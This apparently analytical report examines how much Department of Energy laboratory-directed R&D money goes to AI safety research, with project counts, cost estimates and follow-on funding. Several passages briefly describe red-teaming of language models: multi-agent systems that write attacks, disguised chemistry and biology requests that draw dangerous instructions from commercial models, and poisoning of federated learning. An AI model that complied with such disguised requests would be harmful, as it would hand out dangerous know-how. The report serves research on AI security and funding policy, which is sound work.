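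Cyberwheel is AI for security because the team worked on protecting the network and did not test whether an intruder could learn to recognize the agent's decoys or trick the agent into disrupting legitimate traffic.

Another Oak Ridge project, 11053, developed intrusion detection for vehicles and industrial equipment that adapts to new attacks and can tell an attack from an ordinary fault. The researchers reported fewer false alarms and faster detection than with standard methods.

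Project 11450 put small attack-detection models on connected devices such as cameras. It used federated learning, in which devices train a shared model by exchanging model updates instead of raw data. The shared model detected attacks more accurately than models trained at a single site, including some it had not seen before. But federated learning also creates a risk, because an attacker who controls a device could send false updates to the shared model. ORNL's published results cover detecting attacks on the devices but not this risk to the AI itself.

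#### Testing language models for science

A more direct study of AI trustworthiness at Oak Ridge may not have used LDRD money. In *SciTrust 2.0*, Herron, Yin and Wang (2025) tested four language models specialized for science and three general-purpose commercial models on truthfulness, adversarial robustness, scientific safety and scientific ethics. The general-purpose models did better overall in each area, and OpenAI's o4-mini did best on truthfulness and adversarial robustness.

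This result matters to laboratories that are adapting models to their own fields, because they might assume that a model trained on scientific papers is safer for scientists. It does not show that specialization makes models less trustworthy, because the commercial developers may have started with more capable models or put more work into safety training. Researchers would have to test the same model before and after specialization to separate these explanations.

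### Sandia, Pacific Northwest and Idaho

Sandia spends more on LDRD than any other laboratory, and its researchers are interested in trustworthy AI. In *Toward Certifying Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a poster for software engineers, they asked how to fit the evaluation of AI models into existing quality assurance, and how to turn measures of trustworthiness into something developers can act on. They argued that what counts as trustworthy depends on the application. For example, a model that sorts maintenance reports might need to be explainable, while one that monitors a machine might need to work despite a broken sensor.

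The poster does not establish that LDRD paid for this research. Pacific Northwest and Idaho may have funded relevant projects despite the lack of examples from them. These two laboratories and Sandia accounted for about 37 percent of LDRD spending in fiscal year 2025, so even a few core projects there could considerably change this account of what LDRD has funded.

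## How much of the money goes to this research?

No official figure exists for how much LDRD money goes to AI safety, but the laboratories' project lists give a rough idea. Argonne and Oak Ridge finished 228 LDRD projects in fiscal year 2025. AI featured in 58 of them, and two, or 0.9 percent of all 228, were core AI safety projects. Including seven adjacent projects raises the share to 3.9 percent.

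### What the official reports leave out

The Department of Energy's report to Congress for fiscal year 2025 gives each laboratory's spending and number of projects, but not what the projects were about. Its last appendix, "FY 2025 Project Listing", contains only the words "provided separately".

Congress never asked for a breakdown of LDRD spending by subject. A 1996 law requires the annual report to cover how far LDRD supports the national security mission. The conferees on the fiscal year 2001 spending bill asked how much went to salaries, equipment and travel. Three years later, the House Appropriations Committee called the report a "significant burden" for the department, said it did little to resolve the committee's concerns, and asked for something simpler.

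Some earlier project lists are public. The Department of Energy posted one as a separate file with its *FY 2014 LDRD Report*. Its *Report on Laboratory Directed Research and Development at the DOE National Laboratories* (2019) includes the list for fiscal year 2018, which gives every project's title, cost, and start and end dates. The 2020 report of the same title mentions a project list in its table of contents, but the public file ends before the list.

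Readers can therefore add up AI spending project by project for 2018, but not for 2025. The department could probably produce a current figure easily, since it evidently still compiles the list and would only have to label each entry by subject.

### The count at Argonne and Oak Ridge

Without the department's list, the best sources are the laboratories' own reports. Argonne National Laboratory lists 133 projects that ended in fiscal year 2025, and ORNL lists 95. (Argonne's introduction gives the year as 2024, but this must be a slip, because 86 of the project numbers begin with 2025, the year the project started.)

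We count a project as an AI project if its title mentions AI or an AI technique, such as machine learning or language models, or if it belonged to Oak Ridge's AI Initiative. We put each project in one category based on its main aim, and we use the published summary when it conflicts with the title. The denominator is all finished projects, not only those about AI.

| | Argonne | Oak Ridge | Both |
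|---|---|---|---|
| Finished projects | 133 | 95 | 228 |
| AI projects | 45 | 13 | 58 |
| Core AI safety | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Adjacent | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| AI for security | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Other uses of AI | 39 | 7 | 46 |

The two core projects are Argonne's SAFER-AI and Oak Ridge's withheld vulnerability study. Argonne's adjacent projects are 2025-0411, 2025-0447, 2025-0464, 2025-0492 and 2025-0496, and Oak Ridge's are 11481 and 11960. All three AI for security projects (11049, 11053 and 11450) come from Oak Ridge's AI Initiative. Published summaries support these classifications, except for the vulnerability study, which has only a title. Most of the 46 projects in the "other uses of AI" row were classified by title alone.

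A quarter of the finished projects involved AI, and at Argonne a third did. But only about one AI project in 29 was mainly about the ways AI can fail or cause harm. Most of the rest used AI to do science, for example to identify galaxy clusters, design battery electrolytes or speed up climate models.

Interest in AI seems to be growing at Argonne. Of the finished projects that began in fiscal year 2025, 42 percent were about AI, compared with 19 percent of those that began earlier. Part of this difference could come from AI projects being shorter, because a project that started in 2025 appears in the list only if it also ended that year.

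Argonne appears to have made a special call for AI proposals in 2025, although its report does not mention one. Its last 19 project numbers for that year, from 0486 to 0504, include 17 AI projects, on subjects as different as wastewater and particle accelerators. SAFER-AI was the only core project among the 17, and two more were adjacent, so any such call mostly funded uses of AI rather than research on its risks.

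The choice of categories matters most within Oak Ridge's AI Initiative, which finished six projects. One was core, two were adjacent, and three were AI for security. The share that counts as AI safety is therefore 17 percent, half, or all of the projects, depending on which categories are included. The titles give some support to both the lowest and the highest figure.

### Doubtful cases

Only two projects count as core, so reclassifying one changes the core share considerably. The most important case is the vulnerability study, "Artificial Intelligence Models Vulnerability Research at Scale". The title most naturally refers to weaknesses in AI models, but it could also mean that the team used AI models to look for weaknesses in other software. The project would then be AI for security, and the core share would fall to 0.4 percent. Anyone who went by titles alone would probably also count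 Oak Ridge's "Assurance of Artificial Intelligence for Science Applications" as core, which would raise the share to 1.3 percent.

The boundary of the adjacent category is less clear still. Five projects outside it have some claim to be included:

- Argonne's 2025-0488 involved "benchmarking" AI agents that search for new materials. This could mean testing how reliable the agents are, or only how quickly they find something useful.
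- Argonne's 2025-0399 combined generative models with theoretical limits to predict rare disasters. The limits might serve as a check on the models.
- Argonne's 2024-0136 used machine learning to study how extreme weather affects power and transportation. It dealt with uncertainty, but apparently in the weather and the grid more than in the AI.
- Argonne's 2025-0359 evaluated programs that predict the shapes of proteins. The title doesn't mention AI, but the best-known programs of this kind are neural networks.
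- Oak Ridge's 11748 studied how visual displays could help people and AI make decisions together. A good display might help a person notice when the AI is wrong.

Including all five would bring the core and adjacent projects to 14, or 6.1 percent of the total. A stricter reader might exclude all five and Oak Ridge's materials discovery project (11960), which had a weak connection to trustworthiness. That would leave eight projects, or 3.5 percent.

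The AI for security category could also be larger, depending on what counts as a threat. Argonne had one project on tracking viruses in wastewater and another on gathering information about nuclear proliferation, and Oak Ridge's nonproliferation initiative worked on models that learn from a few examples. Counting these would bring the category from three projects to six.

### What a list of finished projects misses

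The 228 finished projects are only 56 percent of the 408 projects active at the two laboratories during the year. The core share of active projects would be 0.5 percent if none of the other 180 were core, and 2.7 percent if nine of them were. The lists of finished projects do not show which figure is closer.

Lists of finished projects also lag behind current interests. A three-year project that ended in September 2025 began in October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and was proposed even earlier. A laboratory that has since become worried about language models might have several relevant projects under way and none finished. Los Alamos's project on AI testing and risk, for example, would not appear in such a list until it ended.

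The share of projects that finish in a given year also varies widely. In fiscal year 2020, according to the Department of Energy, Argonne completed 82 of its 142 projects, but Oak Ridge completed only 15 of 154. Counting only Oak Ridge's finished projects that year would have missed nine-tenths of its program. Even in 2025, Argonne finished 70 percent of its active projects and Oak Ridge 44 percent, so the combined figures give more weight to Argonne and to short projects.

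Titles cause errors in both directions. Argonne's "Self-Aware Condition Monitoring Framework" sounds like advanced AI but was about predicting when heaters in nuclear power plants need maintenance. Its "Intelligent Analysis of Scattering and Spectroscopic Signatures of Quantum Materials" used a type of neural network but is not among the 45 because the title does not mention AI by name. Titles can also hide safety research, as in Livermore's project on low-power chips.

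Secrecy also makes the count less certain. Oak Ridge's withheld study appears in the list, but a laboratory might leave out a classified project. This is probably a bigger problem at the weapons laboratories, which spent two-thirds of the money, compared with about 10 percent for Argonne and Oak Ridge together.

The 0.9 percent is therefore a poor guide to the whole program. Even if the 228 projects were a random sample of all LDRD projects, finding two core AI safety projects would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 0.1 to 3.1 percent. The sample is not random, so the real uncertainty is larger. The count is better evidence that core AI safety was a small part of the finished work at these two laboratories, since the share would still be only a few percent if several projects had been misclassified.

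Other laboratories publish enough to extend the count. Berkeley Lab links to a list of its fiscal year 2025 projects, and Livermore and Los Alamos publish annual reports on their programs. The most useful source might be SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory's *Active Projects*, which has a page for each year since fiscal year 2015. Because it lists active projects, the count would not be limited to finished work, and the yearly pages could show when AI safety first appeared.

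### From projects to dollars

Argonne and Oak Ridge do not publish the cost of each finished project, so converting projects into dollar amounts requires assumptions. The figures below are illustrations for fiscal year 2025, not estimates of what the laboratories spent.

| Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|
| 1 percent of all LDRD spending | $10.1 million |
| The core share of finished projects (2 of 228), applied to all LDRD spending | $8.8 million |
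| The core and adjacent share (9 of 228), applied to all LDRD spending | $39.7 million |
| Two projects at the national average cost | $0.76 million |
| The two core projects, each at its own laboratory's average cost | $0.48 million |

The estimates in the second and third rows assume that the other 15 laboratories have the same mix of projects as Argonne and Oak Ridge, and that AI safety projects cost as much as other projects. The third row also includes the whole budget of each adjacent project. If those projects spent only a tenth of their money on reliability, the $39.7 million would fall to about $11.9 million.

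The last row is based most closely on projects that certainly existed. It adds Argonne's average of $179,000 to Oak Ridge's $301,000. The total is about 0.5 percent of the $99.6 million the two laboratories spent on LDRD, and continuing projects could raise it.

Costs differ greatly between projects, which an average doesn't show. For fiscal year 2018, the Department of Energy listed costs of $398,336 for an Argonne project to make deep learning easier to adopt and $49,887 for one on machine learning in power systems, which ran for only seven months. Another Argonne project, on electronic materials, started in September, the last month of the fiscal year, and cost $51, but it still counts as one project in an average.

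A group of projects can have a much larger or smaller share of the money than of the project count. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory reports that its 20 Strategic Initiatives, which are large multidisciplinary projects, made up 8 percent of its projects in fiscal year 2025 but took 38 percent of the funding. Its 17 feasibility studies made up 7 percent of projects and took about 1 percent of the funding. That works out to an average of about $3.4 million per Strategic Initiative that year, roughly 30 times the average for a feasibility study. If a laboratory had one core project of each type, it would count two projects, but nearly all the money would go to the Strategic Initiative.

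If Los Alamos's project on AI testing and risk cost as much as the laboratory's average Director's Initiative, about $2.6 million a year, it would have cost more than five times as much as the Argonne and Oak Ridge core projects combined. A few large projects at the weapons laboratories could therefore change total national spending on AI safety considerably without much effect on the number of projects.

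### A comparison with university seed grants

For a sense of scale, the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS) gave five teams a total of just over $515,000 in its fourth round of seed funding, in 2026. The grants ranged from $40,000 to $160,000. The University of Maryland and George Washington University lead TRAILS, a consortium of four universities. Two federal agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Science Foundation, fund it with $20 million.

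The average grant was about $103,000, while the average LDRD project cost $380,000 in a single year. One percent of LDRD spending in fiscal year 2025 would have paid for almost 20 rounds of these grants. But if the two core projects at Argonne and Oak Ridge each cost the average for their laboratory, together they cost slightly less than one round. LDRD could therefore provide much more money for AI safety than can be traced to core projects at these two laboratories.

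TRAILS grants and LDRD projects are not quite equivalent. LDRD pays the salaries of professional staff and some of the laboratory's indirect costs, whereas a university may get more work out of $100,000 by employing a graduate student. The TRAILS amounts are also totals for whole grants, while the LDRD figure is the average for one year of projects that may last three.

They also support different kinds of research. One TRAILS team is trying to make the AI in autonomous drones more reliable when the light changes or an obstacle appears, and a national laboratory could easily fund something similar. The other four teams are studying people and institutions, including how local governments put AI principles into practice and how to rebuild trust after an AI system fails. Most of these projects would have trouble meeting LDRD's requirement that a project be relevant to the Energy Department's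 missions.

The money serves much the same purpose, however. TRAILS expects its teams to produce early results and then compete for larger outside grants, and Argonne describes LDRD as a way to develop ideas until they can get support from regular programs.

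## What happened to the work after the seed money ended?

Sandia and Oak Ridge have said that LDRD supported work behind later federal awards for AI research, but neither has named an LDRD project on AI safety that another sponsor later took over. Argonne's SAFER-AI, which dealt with the misuse of AI, ended in fiscal year 2025 without a reported successor. Livermore's researchers have kept working on trustworthy AI, but largely with more LDRD money.

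### What would count as success

Seed money succeeds most clearly when it leads to follow-on funding from a program or outside sponsor. A project can also succeed by leaving behind a lasting team, a tool that people use, or published results that other researchers build on.

A project can be cited or keep its team together without attracting outside funding. Other researchers have cited Livermore's 2024 study of adversarial robustness, and the small team around Kailkhura has lasted through three projects. But LDRD paid for all three, so the team's survival doesn't show that anyone outside the program was willing to fund its work.

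Argonne National Laboratory planned to apply Nepho, its software for testing how well models read weather plots, to data from a Department of Energy atmospheric research facility to support the office that checks the data's quality. Nepho could become a tool in regular use, but Argonne has not reported whether the office adopted it.

The official reports don't document follow-on funding, which would require identifying the LDRD project, the later award, and what carried over from one to the other. The Department of Energy's annual report to Congress has no section on outcomes, and Argonne's summary of SAFER-AI lists no later sponsor. Elizabeth Wheeler, who directs the program at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, says that projects often lay the foundation for new programs, but she gives no figures. Most of the evidence therefore comes from announcements in which laboratories celebrate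 new awards.

### Sandia's energy security projects

The best-documented case is at Sandia National Laboratories. AI-FORTS, a program in the Energy Department's Office of Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response (CESER), deals with AI-enabled threats to energy systems and the trustworthiness of AI used in them. Sandia's *Multiple teams receive funding to protect energy infrastructure against AI-enabled threats* (August 2026) describes four projects that the program funds there.

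| Project | Main aim | Category |
|---|---|---|
| STAISYS | Test how AI in energy systems performs under simulated attack | Core |
| CALYPSO | Detect attacks and explain their causes to operators | AI for security |
| GANDALF | Find threats to the power grid with language models | AI for security |
| CyPhyAI | Choose and coordinate responses to attacks | AI for security |

Two of the AI for security projects also include work on trust. The CALYPSO team plans to give operators measures of confidence in its warnings, and the GANDALF team plans to measure how often its models hallucinate.

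Sandia National Laboratories says the work draws on earlier efforts, including LDRD research on tools for finding vulnerabilities in energy systems. Its only specific example is GANDALF, which builds on the project Communications and Cybersecurity for the Energy Edge. This is good evidence of follow-on funding, because a federal office with its own budget is paying to extend work the laboratory had already begun. But the earlier project was apparently about grid cybersecurity rather than AI safety. Sandia does not connect STAISYS, the one core project, to any particular LDRD project.

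LDRD may therefore lead to AI safety research indirectly. A team that has learned to simulate attacks on a substation already has much of what it needs to test an AI system that a utility later installs there. If this is common, a count of core LDRD projects understates what the program has made possible. But it only works when the AI is installed in something the laboratory already knows how to protect. Sandia gave no amounts for the awards or the earlier work, so the seed money cannot be compared with what followed.

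CESER could plausibly sponsor later work at other laboratories too. According to *Security of Artificial Intelligence*, from the National Laboratory of the Rockies (formerly the National Renewable Energy Laboratory), the office sponsors the laboratory's work on AI that defends small power sources connected to the grid. The laboratory and Cornell Tech are developing a red-teaming method to find weaknesses in the AI models themselves.

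### Oak Ridge's AI Initiative

In 2024, the Department of Energy awarded $67 million for AI in science, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory led or co-led six of the winning projects. In the laboratory's *ORNL projects included in $67 million from DOE for AI in science*, Prasanna Balaprakash, who leads its AI Initiative, said the initiative had supported "several" of the six. LDRD pays for the initiative, so this is another case of follow-on funding, but Balaprakash did not name the projects.

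Only one of the six projects has a title about trustworthiness. "Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning for Science: Building Sustainable and Trustworthy Foundation Models", led by Olivera Kotevska at Oak Ridge, is meant to let institutions develop AI together while protecting sensitive scientific data. Its main aim is to build models for science, so it is adjacent to AI safety work. The other five deal with topics such as energy-efficient algorithms, supercomputer software and the control of complex systems.

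The AI Initiative may well have supported Kotevska's project. It had paid for project 11450, which also used federated learning, though to detect attacks on connected devices. But Oak Ridge has not linked the initiative to Kotevska's project, and the initiative could have supported several of the winners but not this one.

Balaprakash also had an interest in crediting the initiative, because he led it and was Oak Ridge's lead on one of the winning projects. Thomas Potok, another winner, noted that Oak Ridge had more than 25 years of experience in machine learning and AI. That experience might have convinced reviewers even without the initiative.

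Oak Ridge's Center for AI Security Research, which studies the vulnerabilities and risks of AI, has a less certain connection to LDRD. LDRD may have helped to start the center, but the public evidence does not establish this. Oak Ridge's 2023 announcement, *ORNL launches Center for AI Security Research*, describes the center as expanding the laboratory's "long-standing Artificial Intelligence for Science and National Security research initiative". It names the Air Force Research Laboratory and the Department of Homeland Security as partners and does not mention LDRD. The older initiative may be the AI Initiative under another name, since Balaprakash was director of AI programs at the time, but Oak Ridge has not said so. The center has lasted, and Oak Ridge's *Photon framework scales AI vulnerability discovery* describes a tool that the center's researchers built to search for weaknesses in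 AI models on a supercomputer. The tool's subject closely matches the title of project 11740, the LDRD study whose results Oak Ridge withheld, but the laboratory has not connected them.

### What followed SAFER-AI

Argonne continued to work on red teaming after SAFER-AI ended, but apparently with different people. Argonne's *Making LLMs Safer for Scientific Applications*, from August 2026, describes a system in which several AI agents cooperate to write attacks on language models used in science. For example, one agent supplies scientific knowledge, another writes the attack, and a third checks that it is plausible. The researchers also designed a layered defense and are building prototypes of both the attack system and the defense.

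The paper behind this work, *Toward Reliable, Safe, and Secure LLMs for Scientific Applications* (Chaturvedi, Bergerson and Mallick, 2026), argues that general safety tests miss many dangers specific to research. It demonstrates disguised requests in chemistry, biology and infrastructure on GPT-3.5, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and reports that such models can still give dangerous instructions.

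None of the three authors was among SAFER-AI's investigators, and Argonne National Laboratory mentions neither SAFER-AI nor LDRD in its account. There is one link to the program through Tanwi Mallick, who led a different LDRD project, on using language models to analyze climate risk, which ended in fiscal year 2025. That project could have given Mallick experience useful for the safety research. This would be a real benefit of LDRD, but it is very hard to find in project records.

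It is too early to look for a successor to Los Alamos National Laboratory's project on AI testing and risk. Director's Initiatives there typically last one or two years, and the laboratory described the project's work as still to come. Late in fiscal year 2025, the laboratory began communicating more with its LDRD teams about planning for what follows a project.

### The Genesis Mission as a possible sponsor

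President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to speed up scientific discovery with AI. The mission is the most obvious new source of money for laboratories that have done AI research with LDRD funds. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026) describes a $293 million competition whose topics include "Cybersecurity for AI-driven Science Workflows". Phase I awards are $500,000 to $750,000 over nine months, and Phase II awards are $6 million to $15 million over three years.

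The first selections came in July 2026. According to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026), universities led 168 of the 278 projects, national laboratories led 87, and companies and nonprofit organizations led the rest. The accompanying list from the Department of Energy (2026) gives titles but no descriptions, so any count by subject is approximate.

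Nine titles suggest that the main aim is to protect AI models, or research that depends on them, from attack or failure. For example, the University of Arkansas leads a project on attacks against AI models in power grids, and North Carolina State University leads one on defending AI agents that do scientific work. The nine make up 3.2 percent of the selections, whereas core AI safety projects made up 0.9 percent of finished LDRD projects at Argonne and Oak Ridge. If all nine are Phase I awards, they total between $4.5 million and $6.75 million.

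The numbers are small, but the difference makes sense because the department named security as a topic. Researchers therefore knew there was money for it and did not have to compete only against proposals to use AI for discovery.

Universities lead eight of the nine projects. Bogdan Nicolae at Argonne leads the other, SPOTTER-AI, which is about tracing threats to the mission's scientific workflows and finding their source. None of SAFER-AI's three investigators leads a project on the July list, but they could still be team members, since the list names only leaders.

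Argonne finished 133 LDRD projects in fiscal year 2025, a third of them about AI. None of the researchers who led them leads any of the eight Argonne projects selected in July in a competition built around AI. This is weak evidence against LDRD as preparation for outside funding, because it covers one competition and one year of finished projects, and because earlier or continuing LDRD projects may have helped the winners.

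Other rounds seem to have offered less for AI security. A Department of Energy list of $87 million in AI investments from 2025 has 31 entries, all at national laboratories, and none has a title about security or assurance. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (October 2026) covers 12 Phase II projects worth $159 million. At least nine have aims other than AI security, such as designing enzymes, operating a fusion device or correcting errors in quantum computers.

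The Genesis Mission may be paying for some AI safety work that these lists miss. The consortium that develops its AI models has a "Safety and Security" team. The Department of Energy has said that NNSA will handle the mission's national security challenges through a separate mechanism. That mechanism could be a better fit for a project on weapons misuse, such as SAFER-AI, and its awards might be less public.

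Winners of Phase I awards can now compete for larger Phase II awards. Applications are due on 17 December 2026, though the department said the date could change. If SPOTTER-AI wins one, Argonne would gain a large AI security project, but LDRD would deserve credit only if the team had built on LDRD-funded work.

### The people LDRD supported

LDRD can have a lasting effect through the people it trains, even if no one continues their projects. GAO counted the people at the three weapons laboratories who depended on LDRD in fiscal year 2015. The breakdown by type of job comes from Exchange Monitor's report on the audit.

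| LDRD support in fiscal year 2015 | Positions | Share of all 28,143 | Researchers | Students and postdocs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one hour | 4,556 | 16.2% | – | – |
| At least half of working time | 1,015 | 3.6% | 38.9% | 54.8% |
| At least half, and also in 2012–2014 | 167 | 0.6% | 74.3% | 15.0% |

About 556 students and postdoctoral researchers spent at least half their time on LDRD, and the laboratories told GAO that they saw these positions as a way to recruit permanent staff. Only about one in six of the people who relied mainly on LDRD in 2015 had also done so over the previous three years, and most of those were established researchers. Heavy support from LDRD was therefore temporary for most people, which fits the laboratories' description of it as a way to recruit.

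The figures do not show how many of the students and postdocs stayed, and they are more than ten years old and contain no information about AI. In fiscal year 2025, LDRD supported 63 percent of the postdocs at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The share there calculated from GAO's 2004 figures was 61 percent, so the program's importance to the laboratory's postdocs has probably changed little, although the two counts may define support differently.

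When a postdoc learns to test AI models at Los Alamos and then joins an AI company, the laboratory loses a potential recruit, but the training may be just as valuable to AI safety as if the postdoc had stayed. To measure this effect, the laboratories would have to track people after they leave.

### Did the seed money make the difference?

Even a well-documented case of follow-on funding does not show that LDRD caused it. Laboratories try to choose their best proposals, and strong teams are more likely to find outside money with or without LDRD. None of the announcements from Sandia or Oak Ridge compares the winners with teams the laboratory turned down.

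Suppose a laboratory ranks 100 proposals and funds the top 40 through LDRD. Three years later, 20 of the funded teams (50 percent) have an outside sponsor, compared with 12 of the 60 unfunded teams (20 percent). LDRD seems to have raised the share of teams with a sponsor by 30 percentage points.

A fairer test would compare teams close to the cutoff, whose proposals were of similar quality. If 4 of the 10 lowest-ranked funded teams found a sponsor, and 3 of the 10 highest-ranked unfunded teams did, the difference would be only 10 percentage points. With groups this small, that could easily be chance, but the laboratories could combine their results over several years to get larger groups.

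The labs already have some of the information needed to compare funded and unfunded work. Berkeley Lab funded 113 projects from 170 submissions for fiscal year 2026, leaving at least 57 submissions unfunded. Los Alamos has a track that lets teams compete for a second year of LDRD money after completing a one-year project. It could follow both the winners and the losers to find out what the second year added.

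The size of a later award can also make seed money look more effective than it was. If a $380,000 LDRD project leads to a $6 million award, the laboratory could say that each dollar of seed money brought in almost $16. But if the project only raised the team's chance of winning from 40 to 50 percent, the expected gain was $600,000, or about $1.60 per dollar.

The gain for the country may be even smaller, because the federal program would otherwise have given the $6 million to another applicant. If that applicant also worked on AI security, LDRD changed who did the research more than how much was done. The benefit would then depend on whether the LDRD team did better work than the other applicant would have.

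The best argument for LDRD is that it pays for work before any sponsor has asked for it. Kristin Persson of Berkeley Lab says most government funding favors projects that have early results, while LDRD lets researchers explore untested ideas. She directs the Materials Project, a database for designing new materials, which began with LDRD money and now has more than 650,000 registered users. If she is right, teams just below the LDRD cutoff should have much more trouble finding sponsors than teams just above it, so the comparison of similar proposals would also test this argument.

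The timing of the Genesis Mission gives the argument some support. SAFER-AI had finished before President Trump signed the order creating the mission. The Department of Energy published its request for applications, *The Genesis Mission* (2026), on 17 March 2026, with Phase I applications due on 28 April. A team with a year of LDRD work behind it could have used those six weeks to explain its results, while a team starting from nothing would have had to find a question, recruit partners and write a proposal.

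This advantage is greatest for questions that have no sponsor yet, such as those about an unfamiliar kind of failure that no agency has begun to worry about. It was weaker for AI security at Oak Ridge, which had the Air Force Research Laboratory and the Department of Homeland Security as partners in 2023, so by then LDRD was not the only possible source of money for that work.

### When no sponsor wants to continue

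If no sponsor appears, the researchers need other work to pay their salaries. They can propose a new LDRD project on a related question, as the Livermore group seems to have done, or join a project that already has funding. Their expertise may survive, but the next sponsor will largely decide what they use it for.

CESER, for example, funds research on AI in energy systems, while the Genesis Mission's cybersecurity topic covers AI in scientific work. Neither is an obvious sponsor for testing whether a commercial chatbot would help a stranger make a weapon. A SAFER-AI researcher could move to one of these programs and do valuable work, but research on the original question would still need funding. NNSA, the Department of Homeland Security or the model developers would be better candidates to provide it.

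The loss is greater for AI testing than for much of the laboratories' other research. Measurements of an alloy remain true after a materials project ends, but an AI test has to be repeated to stay useful, because a 2025 model's score reveals little about a model released a year later. If testing one model took two weeks, keeping up with six new models a year would take 12 weeks, or about a quarter of one researcher's time. That would cost little, but LDRD is meant for research and development, and routine testing would be hard to justify as a new project every year.

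A laboratory can reduce the loss by publishing what another group would need to restart the work, including the software, the questions and the scoring rules. Argonne has already released the Nepho software. It could probably publish much of SAFER-AI too, because the team based its tests on non-sensitive technologies. Oak Ridge's withheld study would be harder to pass on.
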